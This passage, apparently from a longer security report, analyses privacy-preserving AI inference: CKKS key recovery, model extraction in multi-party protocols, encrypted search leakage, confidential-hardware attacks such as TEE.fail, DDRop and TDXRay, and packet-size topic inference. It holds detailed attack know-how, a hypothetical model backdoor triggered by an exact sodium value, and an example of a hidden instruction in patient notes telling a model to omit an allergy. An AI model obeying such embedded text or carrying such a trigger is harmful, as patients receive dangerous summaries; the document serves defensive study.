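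The company doesn't see the blood values, and the clinic learns only the score and the general structure of the network. Most of these protocols assume that both parties are semi-honest. When the clinic splits its data between several servers, security also requires that the servers don't pool their shares.

### Proving which model ran

A dishonest company could save money by answering from a smaller model, or could even return random scores. In *Conan*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise most recent work on private inference for focusing on privacy and overlooking the service's quality and reliability.

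A proof of inference deals with part of this problem. The company first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. With each score, it sends a proof that the committed model produces this score from these blood values, and the clinic checks the proof. This works if the company can't construct a convincing proof of a false statement and if the clinic has the right fingerprint. In the basic version, the company needs to see the blood values to run the model, so the proof protects the model's secrecy and the correctness of the calculation, but not the patient's privacy.

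The proof covers only the calculation. Suppose someone planted a backdoor during training, so that the model reports a low risk whenever the sodium value is exactly 141.3. The committed model does produce "low risk" for such a patient, so the proof is valid. It would also be valid for a model that was trained on wrong labels or that works badly for children. The clinic therefore needs someone to test the committed model, but ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger.

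| Technique | What it hides, and from whom | What it assumes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Blood values and score, from the company | The clinic keeps its key private and, with CKKS, its exact results too | The company returns a wrong score |
| Multi-party computation | Blood values and score, from the company; parameters, from the clinic | Both follow the protocol | The clinic cheats and extracts the model |
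| Proof of inference | Parameters, from the clinic | The clinic has the fingerprint of a trustworthy model | The company proves the output of a bad model |

### How one shared result exposes the key

Suppose the clinic sends the decrypted score back to the company, perhaps to help it monitor the model's accuracy. In the toy version, the company has the pair (12, 60) and now learns that it decrypts to 23. Decryption computes 12 · s + 60, so the company can write

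12 · s = 23 − 60 = −37 = 60 (mod 97)

and find that s = 5. It can then decrypt everything that the clinic has encrypted with this key, although it followed the protocol throughout.

If the clinic had shared the exact message, 22, the company would not have known the error. Errors of −1, 0, 1 and 2 would give keys of 21, 13, 5 and 94, and the company couldn't tell from this pair which was right. A CKKS result includes the error, so sharing the result reveals the only thing that protected the key.

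CKKS met the standard definition of security despite this flaw, which Li and Micciancio discovered. In that definition, the attacker can choose messages and see them encrypted, but never sees a decrypted result. Seeing the result of an exact scheme wouldn't help an attacker who knows the messages and the calculation, because they can already work it out. For approximate schemes, Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition in which the attacker also sees decrypted results.

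They tested the attack on the main open-source CKKS libraries of the time, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. The programs computed variances and two common functions on encrypted numbers, with 100 runs for each setting. At most settings, the attack recovered the key every time. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly for encryption and computation.

The attack failed in some runs with extreme settings because rounding in the software made the results imprecise. Li and Micciancio describe a second method that should work in those cases in theory, but they didn't run it. More accurate software was generally easier to attack. The attack failed more often on one library only because of a small rounding error in its code, and it worked much better once the researchers corrected the error.

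A clinic that does not share its scores faces little risk from this attack. The risk is greater when several hospitals encrypt their records under one public key and a cloud service computes statistics for researchers. A researcher who receives a legitimate average and can also see its encrypted form could recover the secret key and read every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a similar risk for organisations that pool encrypted data to train a model and then receive the model unencrypted.

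### Repairing approximate encryption

One repair is to add more random noise to a result before sharing it. If the noise is different each time, an attacker can request the same result repeatedly and average the noise away. The software can prevent this by deriving the noise from the encrypted result, so that the same request always gets the same answer. But Li and Micciancio doubt that noise can practically protect an unlimited number of results. Protecting a limited number may be feasible if the operator sets the limit in advance and changes the key when it is reached.

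Another repair is to round the result, for example by sharing 20 instead of 23. The operator has to choose the settings so that rounding almost always removes the error, which in effect makes the scheme exact. Li and Micciancio considered this more promising than adding noise, though it needs a careful analysis of how errors build up. Exact schemes have had problems too, because many implementations tolerate a small chance of a wrong decryption, and attackers can use those mistakes to recover keys.

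After Li and Micciancio warned the libraries' developers in October 2020, some told users not to share decrypted results, while others changed the software. The attack no longer worked on new versions of HElib and PALISADE. In *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) examined which applications the attack affects and extended their own library in response. Cheon is one of the inventors of CKKS.

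Developers can base the amount of noise on the error that a calculation typically produces or on the largest error it could produce. The typical error is smaller, so using it gives more precise results. However, *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) shows that attackers can still recover keys from systems that rely on the typical error, even if the developers follow the noise formula that Li and colleagues published in 2022. To keep a system safe, developers have to use the largest possible error and accept less precise results.

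Researchers still use CKKS because it is fast. *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures* (Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, 2024) calls such schemes particularly suitable for machine learning but describes their risks as inherent.

### A clinic that breaks the rules

Multi-party protocols fail in a different way if the clinic is malicious. Suppose a unit inside the network computes −4. ReLU would turn this into 0, hiding the value from anyone trying to reconstruct the model. But the clinic holds a share of the −4 and can secretly add 100 to that share. ReLU then receives 96 and passes it on unchanged. The clinic subtracts 100 from its share of the output, and the next layer receives −4.

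The clinic has removed the ReLU step without the company noticing. If the clinic removes every ReLU step in the network, only weighted sums remain, and it can choose inputs that let it solve for the parameters.

Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) showed in *Muse* that this attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's ordinary answers. They also report that it recovers the parameters exactly. The number of queries depends on the network's number of parameters, not its depth. They worked with image networks, and a language model with billions of parameters would presumably require far more queries, which a company might notice.

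Their own protocol, Muse, attaches a secret tag to the client's shares so that the company can detect changes. After the client submits its input, Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as a similar semi-honest protocol and sends 1.4 times as much data. These figures exclude the preparation before the input arrives, when Muse does most of its cryptographic work. Fang and colleagues put Muse's total computation and communication at about 15 times those of Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it builds on.

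Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2021) followed with SIMC, which Fang and colleagues report needs at least four times less computation than Muse and over 28 times less communication. CRISP reduces SIMC's communication by up to 94 percent and its running time by up to 43 percent. These ratios come from different tests and some are best cases, so they can't be multiplied to find the overhead of protection today. They do suggest that protection against malicious clients no longer has to take many times more resources.

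Fang and colleagues also found that SIMC may leak values from inside the model if developers combine it with certain methods of speeding up garbled circuits, especially circuits that the parties reuse. They used such values to recover the weights of one layer almost exactly. The combination causes the leak, so SIMC as originally described is not necessarily vulnerable. But developers who want a faster system could easily make this change without realising that the original security proof no longer applies.

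All three protocols assume that the company follows the rules. Fang and colleagues argue that the company has a reputation to protect, whereas clients are numerous and can be anonymous. That is plausible for a large cloud provider, but less so for an unknown start-up.

### Running times for language models

Language models are much larger than the sepsis model with 20 inputs, and recent progress in running them on encrypted data has mostly been in analysing text rather than generating it. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that divides an encrypted calculation among several graphics processors, and compares it with THOR, a system from 2025, on BERT-Base, a small model that analyses text. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) generated text under encryption with GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

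| System | Task | Graphics processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| THOR | One pass through BERT-Base | One A100 | 602 s |
| TurboFHE | One pass through BERT-Base | One A100 | 24.6 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small reads the prompt | One H100 | 4,630 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small writes one token | One H100 | 544 s |

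The Llama-3-8B result is impressive for a model with eight billion parameters, but it covers only reading the prompt. To write an answer, the server has to choose each token under encryption and feed it back into the model. Earlier systems avoid this by sending every step back to the user's computer, which has to stay connected. Kanpak and Unat keep the whole process on the server. At their speed, a 50-token answer would take about nine hours, even though their model has a tiny fraction of Llama-3-8B's parameters. That speed already includes optimisations that reduced the time per token from 4,715 seconds.

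Computing on encrypted data can take less memory if the data's owner helps. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), the owner repeatedly decrypts and re-encrypts intermediate results, which removes the accumulated error. This kept GPU memory below 10 GB, whereas a version without the owner's help exceeded 80 GB. The main part of the run still took 6,566 seconds (about 109 minutes), and the owner's computer had to work for about 16 minutes.

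Claims that one system is many times faster than another should be read with some care. *Cachemir* (2026), which also runs Llama-3-8B under encryption, estimates the running times of competing systems from the number of operations they need instead of running them. You et al. had to rebuild one competing system from its published description because its code wasn't public.

Researchers have also applied multi-party computation to language models. *FESC* (2026) cites several such systems, including PUMA, which according to its title runs the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B in five minutes. Such times depend heavily on the network between the parties, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table. For now, homomorphic encryption seems practical for classifying a short text or a set of blood values, but not for a chatbot.

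### Searching an encrypted document store

Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper written with the French cybersecurity centre Campus Cyber, predicts that fully encrypted vector databases will arrive very soon. In such a database, the owner encrypts each embedding before uploading it. A user's software encrypts the embedding of the question, and the server finds the closest matches without decrypting anything. A thief who copies the database can't simply use a tool such as vec2text to turn the embeddings back into words.

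The faster schemes let the server work out which of two encrypted embeddings is closer to a third, so it can use ordinary search methods. However, anyone who steals the embeddings can make the same comparisons and learn which documents resemble each other. Slower schemes also hide which records a search returns. Some use private information retrieval, which lets a user fetch a record without the server learning which one. *Privacy-Preserving Product-Quantized Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Framework for Large-scale Datasets* (2026) combines homomorphic encryption with protected hardware, which the next section covers.

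Many schemes show the server which records each search returns, because this makes them faster. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, demonstrated what a server can learn from this. Their attack, SAGE, measures how strongly two records belong together:

link = searches that return both records / searches that return at least one of them

In their example, five searches of a medical store return records {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6}. Records 1 and 2 appear together in two of the three searches that return either one, so their link is 2/3. The link between records 5 and 6 is 1, and the link between records 4 and 5 is 1/4. The server can conclude that records 1 to 4 probably form one group and records 5 to 7 another.

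The server doesn't yet know that one group is about cardiology and the other about dermatology. It can match groups to subjects if it knows roughly how common each subject is, perhaps from public hospital statistics, or if it already knows the subjects of a few records. When the server knew the subjects of 1 percent of the records, SAGE assigned the right subject to an average of 27.8 to 84.3 percent of records, depending on the dataset. When the server had only estimates of how common each subject was, SAGE assigned the right subject to 66.9 percent of a collection of news articles and 36.1 percent of a collection of Yahoo Answers questions. It also identified the subject of 68.1 percent of the searches in the news collection.

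These are subjects, not contents, and the attack assumes that every record has exactly one subject from a known list. But in a medical store, the subject of a search can itself be sensitive. If the server can link a search to a particular patient's doctor, the subject "oncology" may reveal enough about the patient. Giving the records meaningless names doesn't help if those names stay the same from one search to the next.

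SAGE works only for someone who can watch many searches, such as the hosting company. A thief who steals one copy of the database sees no searches, so encrypted search protects better against theft than against a curious host. Encrypted search also protects only the search step. Someone has to decrypt the passages before an ordinary model can read them, and a user can still extract documents by asking the assistant questions.

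### Testing the white paper's table

A table from Hub France IA pairs attacks on AI systems with cryptographic measures, but several of the measures address only part of the attack. The next table covers six of these pairings.

| Attack in the white paper | Recommended measure | What the measure stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of a model from storage | Encryption | A thief who copies the disk | Someone who also has the key |
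| Extraction of a model in operation | Encryption | Theft of the model's files | Copying through permitted queries |
| Backdoor poisoning of data | Authenticated encryption, verifiability | Changes by an outsider | Poison from an authorised source |
| Backdoor activation | Memory and network encryption, verifiability | A swapped model or an altered question | A trigger in a user's own question |
| Extraction of the operator's instructions | Storage and network encryption | Theft of the stored instructions | A user who gets the model to repeat them |
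| Data left behind after retirement | Post-quantum encryption | Decryption by a future quantum computer | Anyone who still has the key |

The entry on extracting a model in operation is the weakest. Elsewhere, the white paper describes attackers who reproduce a model by studying its predictions. Encryption can't prevent this, because a paying customer has to read the answers. Homomorphic encryption may make the attack harder to notice, because a company that can't read its customers' queries can't see that one of them is sending thousands of strange inputs designed to copy the model. Limits on the number of queries still work, since the company can count encrypted queries.

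Authenticated encryption adds a tag that no longer matches if anyone without the key changes the data, so an intruder can't alter training records on a server undetected. But if a hospital employee mislabels scans before the hospital encrypts them, the tag will be valid and the poisoned data will pass the check. Verifiability, which in the white paper means comparing fingerprints of the hardware, software and models, has the same limit. If the model already contained a backdoor when the operator recorded its fingerprint, every later check will pass as long as the model hasn't changed.

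The table is more defensible if it refers only to theft and tampering by outsiders, and the white paper introduces encryption as a protection against external attacks. But an operator who reads only the table could easily conclude that encryption protects against model extraction and authentication protects against poisoning.

Whether encryption protects against tampering depends on its type. The white paper notes that AES-XTS, the usual method for encrypting disks, has no authentication tag. If an intruder alters an encrypted model file, the changed part decrypts to nonsense without any warning. Disk encryption alone therefore protects against a stolen disk but not against corrupted parameters, for which the table lists authenticated encryption as the recommended protection.

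## Confidential hardware and encrypted connections

Homomorphic encryption is still too slow for a chatbot, so companies that want to offer a private one use protected hardware instead. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and prevents the machine's owner from reading it. The server decrypts the user's data only inside that memory, where the model can run at close to normal speed.

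Confidential hardware in a cloud data centre usually protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting each protected machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. Intel's older SGX similarly protects parts of individual programs.

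### One request, from attestation to reply

Suppose a clinic sends a patient's notes to a hosted language model and asks for a summary. In a typical design, the request goes like this:

1. The clinic's software asks the server for an attestation, a signed report of which code it is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The report also contains a public key that the virtual machine has just created.
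2. The clinic's software checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the published code, and uses the public key to agree on a session key.
3. The clinic encrypts the notes with the session key. The provider's network carries them in encrypted form, and the virtual machine decrypts them inside its protected memory.
4. The main processor cuts the text into tokens, and a graphics processor with its own protection runs the model.
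5. The virtual machine encrypts the summary and sends it back.

| Step | What the clinic has to trust | What happens if the trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip maker's keys and firmware | A fake machine passes the check |
| Comparing fingerprints and agreeing on a key | The published code and the clinic's own software | An approved program leaks the notes, or nobody checks it |
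| Decryption | The memory encryption | The host reads the notes |
| Computation | The isolation of both processors | The host infers the notes from their activity |
| Reply | The way the service sends its answer | An eavesdropper infers the topic |

Hub France IA points out that a host could still replace a program or a model with a compromised version, so the clinic has to check fingerprints. Someone also has to read the published code and confirm that it produces the published fingerprint. If the operator keeps the code secret, the clinic learns only that the server is running the same unknown program as before.

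### Interposers on the memory bus

The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard. All three require physical access to the server and control of its software. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail, the latest of the three, takes three minutes and requires a compromised operating system kernel.

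| Attack | Memory type | Affected technology | What the interposer does | What an attacker can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Reads encrypted data | SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Redirects memory addresses | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Reads encrypted data | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

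WireTap and TEE.fail work because the encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Suppose a memory location holds one digit of a secret number. The encrypted digit looks random, but it can take only ten forms. An attacker who has seen what each digit looks like at that location can recognise the secret one without the key. TEE.fail used this to follow a program's table lookups while it signed a message. The lookups revealed a secret number used in the signature, which was then used to recover the signing key.

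*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the move from PCs to servers. To extend protection from 512 MB of memory to 1 TB, Intel gave up the stronger encryption of its earlier SGX chips and the checks that detect altered or outdated data.

The equipment is also cheap. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, says their module costs under 50 euros. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on the kind of set-up that earlier work had priced at about $170,000. Operators of protected systems can no longer credibly argue, as some had, that these attacks are possible only in a laboratory with expensive equipment.

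*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5 that makes the memory module discard selected writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, and the old data decrypts without error. On Intel TDX, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host read its memory, and then restored the original settings. They also made a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one.

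Intel had suggested a stricter memory-integrity mode on its newer chips as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. According to De Meulemeester and colleagues, that mode would stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' machines, but not from forging the attestation of the attacker's own machine.

### Why a leaked attestation key does more damage

A thief who steals an attestation key can sign false reports about any software on any computer, whereas a stolen session key exposes only the conversation it came from. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a machine that Intel rated as fully trusted and up to date, and used it to sign reports for programs running without any protection.

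The clinic's software would find the signature valid, agree on a session key and send the notes to the attacker's machine. Other customers who rely on Intel's signature could make the same mistake. The attacker doesn't have to break into each protected machine, because the victims send the data themselves. They may keep doing so until Intel or the customers learn which key leaked and stop accepting it.

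The problem also affected graphics processors, which have their own attestation. Chuang and colleagues presented a report from an Nvidia processor in a different computer as if it came from their own. A language-model application then passed Nvidia's check while running without any protection.

Customers can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from processors they know to be in a guarded building. Intel says owners can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates those machines present. This restriction would stop someone who took a key from a server in their own home, but not a technician who took one from an approved machine.

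### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel says, as it did in 2021, that its memory encryption was never meant to stop attackers with this kind of access. It does not plan to add WireTap or Battering RAM to the public list of vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged. AMD also rules out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so these machines will probably stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

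The companies have been consistent, but many customers buy this technology to protect their data from the cloud provider, whose staff have physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government as ways to get an interposer into a data centre. A clinic that rents from a large provider may reasonably accept these risks. The risk is much greater for some blockchain networks, which let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation. An attacker can keep that server at home, so the need for physical access offers almost no protection.

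### Attacks by a malicious host

Software attacks are more awkward for the chip makers, because these products are mainly meant to protect against a malicious host. Researchers disclosed several such attacks in 2026.

StackWarp is a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. It lets a host run its own code inside a protected machine by shifting that machine's stack pointer, which tracks a program's working data. The researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and had released most of the updates in July and October 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). For machines with especially high integrity requirements, the researchers also suggest temporarily switching off hyperthreading, which lets one processor core run two tasks at once.

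Fabricked, disclosed by ETH Zurich researchers in April, attacks AMD's protection while the server is starting. A security processor on the chip normally fills in a table of who may access each piece of memory. But the cloud provider's firmware configures the routes that memory traffic takes, and a malicious version can discard the security processor's writes, leaving the table unprepared while the chip reports success. The host can then read protected memory and forge attestation reports, and the attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD issued firmware updates, but in September XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another routing attack with similar results, which sends the security processor's traffic to a device that the attacker controls.

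The most relevant finding for language models comes from *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed users' prompts from machines protected by Intel TDX without decrypting the memory. Before a model can process a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a large table. A malicious host can observe which places in the table the tokenizer visits and, because the table's layout is public, work out the words. Tokenization happens on the main processor before the model starts, so a protected graphics processor doesn't prevent the attack.

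Operators can fix this leak in software. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose memory accesses look the same for any prompt. They tested it with the 128,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.2 and found the slowdown acceptable, because running the model still took most of the time. Intel excludes this type of leak from TDX's guarantees, and AMD's *TDXRay* takes the same position for SEV-SNP. Whoever writes the software inside the protected machine must therefore close such leaks, and users can't determine from attestation whether they have been closed.

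### Private AI services from Apple, Google and Meta

In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and several companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Google and Meta. Some of these companies may not run the affected Intel chips.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. It uses servers with Apple's own chips. Apple says the servers keep no user data after answering and that its staff can't see the requests. Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp in 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute later that year. Both companies also promise that they can't read what users send.

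Outsiders can check some of this. Apple publishes the software images that its servers run and records their fingerprints in a public log, and a user's device won't send a request to a server whose software isn't in the log. Researchers can study the images for ways data could escape. To redirect one person's requests to a server with altered software, Apple would have to list that software publicly. Google and Meta also rely on attestation, so the strength of their promises depends on how much of the fingerprinted code outsiders can inspect.

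Outsiders cannot tell from published code whether someone has installed an interposer in a data centre, so users have to trust the company's guards and inspections. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and operates the service, so its users also have to trust one company in all three roles. A service on Intel or AMD hardware divides these roles between companies, which makes deliberate cheating harder but exposes users to the attacks described above. The 2026 demonstrations targeted Intel and AMD processors, and none showed a breach of these three services.

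### Topics revealed by packet sizes

Even if the server is secure, someone watching the network can learn about a conversation. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. TLS, the standard encryption for web connections, hides the text but not its length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a constant. If C is 20 bytes, packets of 23, 26 and 22 bytes contain 3, 6 and 2 bytes of text. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that such lengths can be enough to reconstruct many answers.

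McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic, using packet sizes and the time between packets. The method also works on many services that group tokens together. The Microsoft researchers sent 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. For each model, they held back 20 of the phrasings to test the classifiers on unseen wording.

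The researchers measured success with a score that is high only if a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms. The score exceeded 98 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini models scored 81.9 to 84.0 percent and Amazon's Nova models 71.2 to 77.5 percent, perhaps because these services send tokens in larger groups.

McDonald and Bar Or then projected that, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an eavesdropper could identify 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations for 17 models with no false alarms. Microsoft's blog post on the study, *Whisper Leak* (2025), gives a range of 5 to 50 percent.

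The experiment was too small to establish the claim about false alarms. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on the 11,716 background questions, its real false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.026 percent (3 divided by 11,716, a standard 95 percent limit). In 10,000 conversations with one on the target topic, that rate would produce about 2.6 false alarms, while the classifier would catch the target conversation at most a fifth of the time. Most of the people it flagged would then not have asked about the topic. Microsoft acknowledges that its estimates are limited by the amount and variety of the data. The experiment also tested just one topic against general questions, and it may be harder to distinguish money laundering from a related topic such as tax evasion.

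On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more of it than two researchers did. Longer conversations would also give an eavesdropper more data to analyze.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had all introduced protections by November 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure add random text of varying length to each streamed response, so that packet size no longer reveals token length. Microsoft says that it tested its own protection and that the attack is no longer a practical risk on Azure. Random padding doesn't change the timing of packets, and an attack using timing alone had scored 84.0 percent against one OpenAI model on Azure, compared with 91.0 percent using size alone. McDonald and Bar Or found that padding, grouping tokens and inserting fake packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it completely.

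A service can avoid most of this leak by sending the whole answer at once, but users then have to wait for it. An eavesdropper can still see the total length and the delay. Protected hardware does not prevent the leak, because the eavesdropper sees the packets after they leave the server.

### The 5 percent figure

Hub France IA puts the performance penalty for confidential virtual machines at around 5 percent. At that rate, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take 10.5.

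The white paper gives no source for its figure and doesn't specify a processor, a model or a type of task, so the figure can't be treated as a measurement for language models on graphics processors. Much of the overhead there should come from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the graphics processor. A large model that is already loaded does a lot of computation on a small amount of text, so it should lose little speed. A service that keeps moving models or long documents on and off the graphics processor could lose more.

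The figure also excludes the overhead of the fixes. Turning off hyperthreading reduces how much work a server can do, a leak-resistant tokenizer is slower, and padded answers use more bandwidth. The white paper sensibly recommends that operators run their own performance tests whenever they add encryption.

### Hidden instructions in protected memory

Confidential hardware and encrypted connections do not check the text a model processes for harmful instructions. Suppose a clinic uses a model to summarize a patient's notes, which include a letter from outside the clinic with a hidden instruction to leave an allergy out of the summary. The attestation is valid, and the memory and connection are encrypted, but the model still processes the instruction. If it follows the instruction, the clinic receives a summary that is dangerous because it omits the allergy.

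As with homomorphic encryption, a provider that can't read its customers' requests can't search them for signs of an attack. Any detector has to run inside the protected machine or on the clinic's own computers, and the clinic has to keep the logs.

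## Whether the four techniques form a category of their own

In its white paper of January 2026, Hub France IA sorts attacks on AI systems by the stage of a project at which they occur, but describes RAG, agents, federated learning and cryptography in a separate section. One argument for doing so has three premises:

1. An ordinary model has a known set of entry points.
2. Each of the four techniques adds an entry point for someone who had none before.
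3. Attacks through these new entry points need different controls.

If all three are true, an operator who protects only the ordinary entry points leaves the new ones unprotected, so a separate category is a useful warning. Hub France IA doesn't make this argument, and its heading, "Other techniques to follow", implies much less.

### What counts as an ordinary model

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker may have against a predictive model, including control of its training data, parameters or source code. They list four for generative models, including "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model reads while it works. The second list therefore already contains the entry point that RAG is supposed to add.

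Whether RAG adds to the attack surface (all the points where an untrusted person can put something into a system or read something out of it) depends on the model it is compared with. Many commercial chatbots now search the web, so retrieval is already part of the ordinary product. The best baseline is a model that reads only its operator's instructions and its user's question, regardless of what is common on the market. Its entry points are those two inputs, its training data, its parameters and its software. An operator can apply this definition to any system, and it gives a short, known list of entry points.

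### Who gains access

RAG gives people who write documents access to an AI system, though they already had some through training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy web domains that a public training set links to and replace their content. With retrieval, such an attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to train on the new content.

Agents fit the argument best because toolmakers, strangers whose text ends up in the agent's memory, and other companies' agents can all put text in the prompt. Agents combine two existing practices, using a model's output automatically and adding outside material to its prompt. The combination lets a stranger's text use the user's access rights, which gives the stranger much more power than changing an answer would. That added power counts against the objection that agents only combine existing practices, though the objection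 fits the way Vassilev and colleagues describe agents.

How federated learning changes the attack surface depends on what the participants did before. If several hospitals used to pool their records on one server, a dishonest member could already add false records, and the server's operator could read everything. Federated learning then gives the member a stronger attack, since it can send any parameters it likes, but gives the operator less access. If the hospitals used to train separately, the operator and the other members gain access they never had. The second comparison is probably more relevant, because hospitals tend to choose federated learning when they can't or won't pool their records.

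Cryptography doesn't fit with the other three techniques, because its main effect is to restrict access. Hub France IA introduces encryption as a new type of defence. It makes more sense to treat cryptography as a possible control at each entry point, with weaknesses of its own. The strongest argument for including it is that it changes what people are willing to share. A clinic may send records to a host that it would otherwise never trust, and a shared CKKS result or a stolen attestation key can then expose data that would have stayed in the clinic. But any security product can encourage people to take more risks, so this effect isn't a reason to group cryptography with the other three.

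### Whether the controls differ

The controls in earlier sections differ from those for an ordinary model. The operator of a document store has to record who wrote each text, the operator of an agent has to limit its actions, and the operator of a federated server has to limit the influence of each update. But these controls also differ from each other, which supports treating the techniques separately more than grouping them. RAG and agents have the most in common, since both need software that tracks where text came from.

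NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for information systems, and a control overlay adapts it to one type of system. In its work on overlays, NIST writes that the catalogue supports managing AI risks with methods similar to those for any software. If so, the new entry points may not need different controls.

However, NIST also expects to modify and supplement the existing controls. General rules about access control and input validation leave out details that determine whether a control works, such as when to check a user's rights (before searching for passages) and how to limit a hospital's model update.

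NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) lists separate planned overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and developers. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which NIST also published, puts agents under generative AI because similar attacks work on both. The overlays separate them, presumably because an agent's ability to act calls for further controls. An institute can therefore reasonably group agents with generative AI when it lists attacks and separate them when it lists controls.

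### Objections to the white paper's grouping

Vassilev and colleagues fit most of the attacks into existing classes, and if those classes work, a new one only adds confusion. They put RAG and agents under generative AI and give malicious updates from federated clients as an example of an attacker controlling the model.

But their taxonomy has two gaps that matter for these techniques. It covers privacy in predictive AI mainly for deployed models, so it barely covers attacks in which a server reconstructs patients' data from updates during training. It also leaves attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity, so it excludes an attack by a cloud technician with an interposer. A hospital that relied on this taxonomy alone could miss both attacks. Still, two extra entries would fill the gaps without a new category.

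Another objection is that the techniques aren't new. Hub France IA introduces them as "recent or lesser-known", but McMahan and colleagues described federated averaging in 2016, and RAG got its name in 2020. Still, the attacks are newer than the techniques (PoisonedRAG dates from 2024), and many operators have only just started using agents. That can justify extra attention for a few years, but newness is temporary and therefore a poor basis for a permanent category.

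The most damaging objection concerns adversarial attacks, a fifth subject in the same section of the white paper. In these attacks, someone alters a model's input to change its output, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. The other four subjects are ways to build or protect a system, not kinds of attack. Hub France IA also says that adversarial attacks are the same as evasion attacks, which it already lists among its main categories and again illustrates with a road sign.

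The section also covers some topics that the main taxonomy already includes. Hub France IA says the taxonomy includes RAG and adversarial attacks but not yet agents or federated learning. Yet its general description of model poisoning uses a malicious participant in federated training as the example. The section therefore looks like a list of remaining items.

The best defence of such a list is that it can still be useful. Hub France IA expects to update its taxonomy as new systems such as agents arrive, so the section may only hold techniques until they are added to the main taxonomy. The main taxonomy draws on the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy rather than the March 2025 edition, which has a section on agents. That may partly explain why agents had still not been added in January 2026.

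The argument works well for agents, fairly well for RAG and federated learning, and badly for cryptography. Even the first three don't belong together, because RAG and agents expose a finished model to text from strangers, while federated learning lets outsiders change the model itself. All four involve several parties who don't fully trust each other, but so does almost any cloud service. They don't form a category with shared attacks or controls, though an operator can use them as a checklist of places to look for trust boundaries.

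### Where current frameworks put the four

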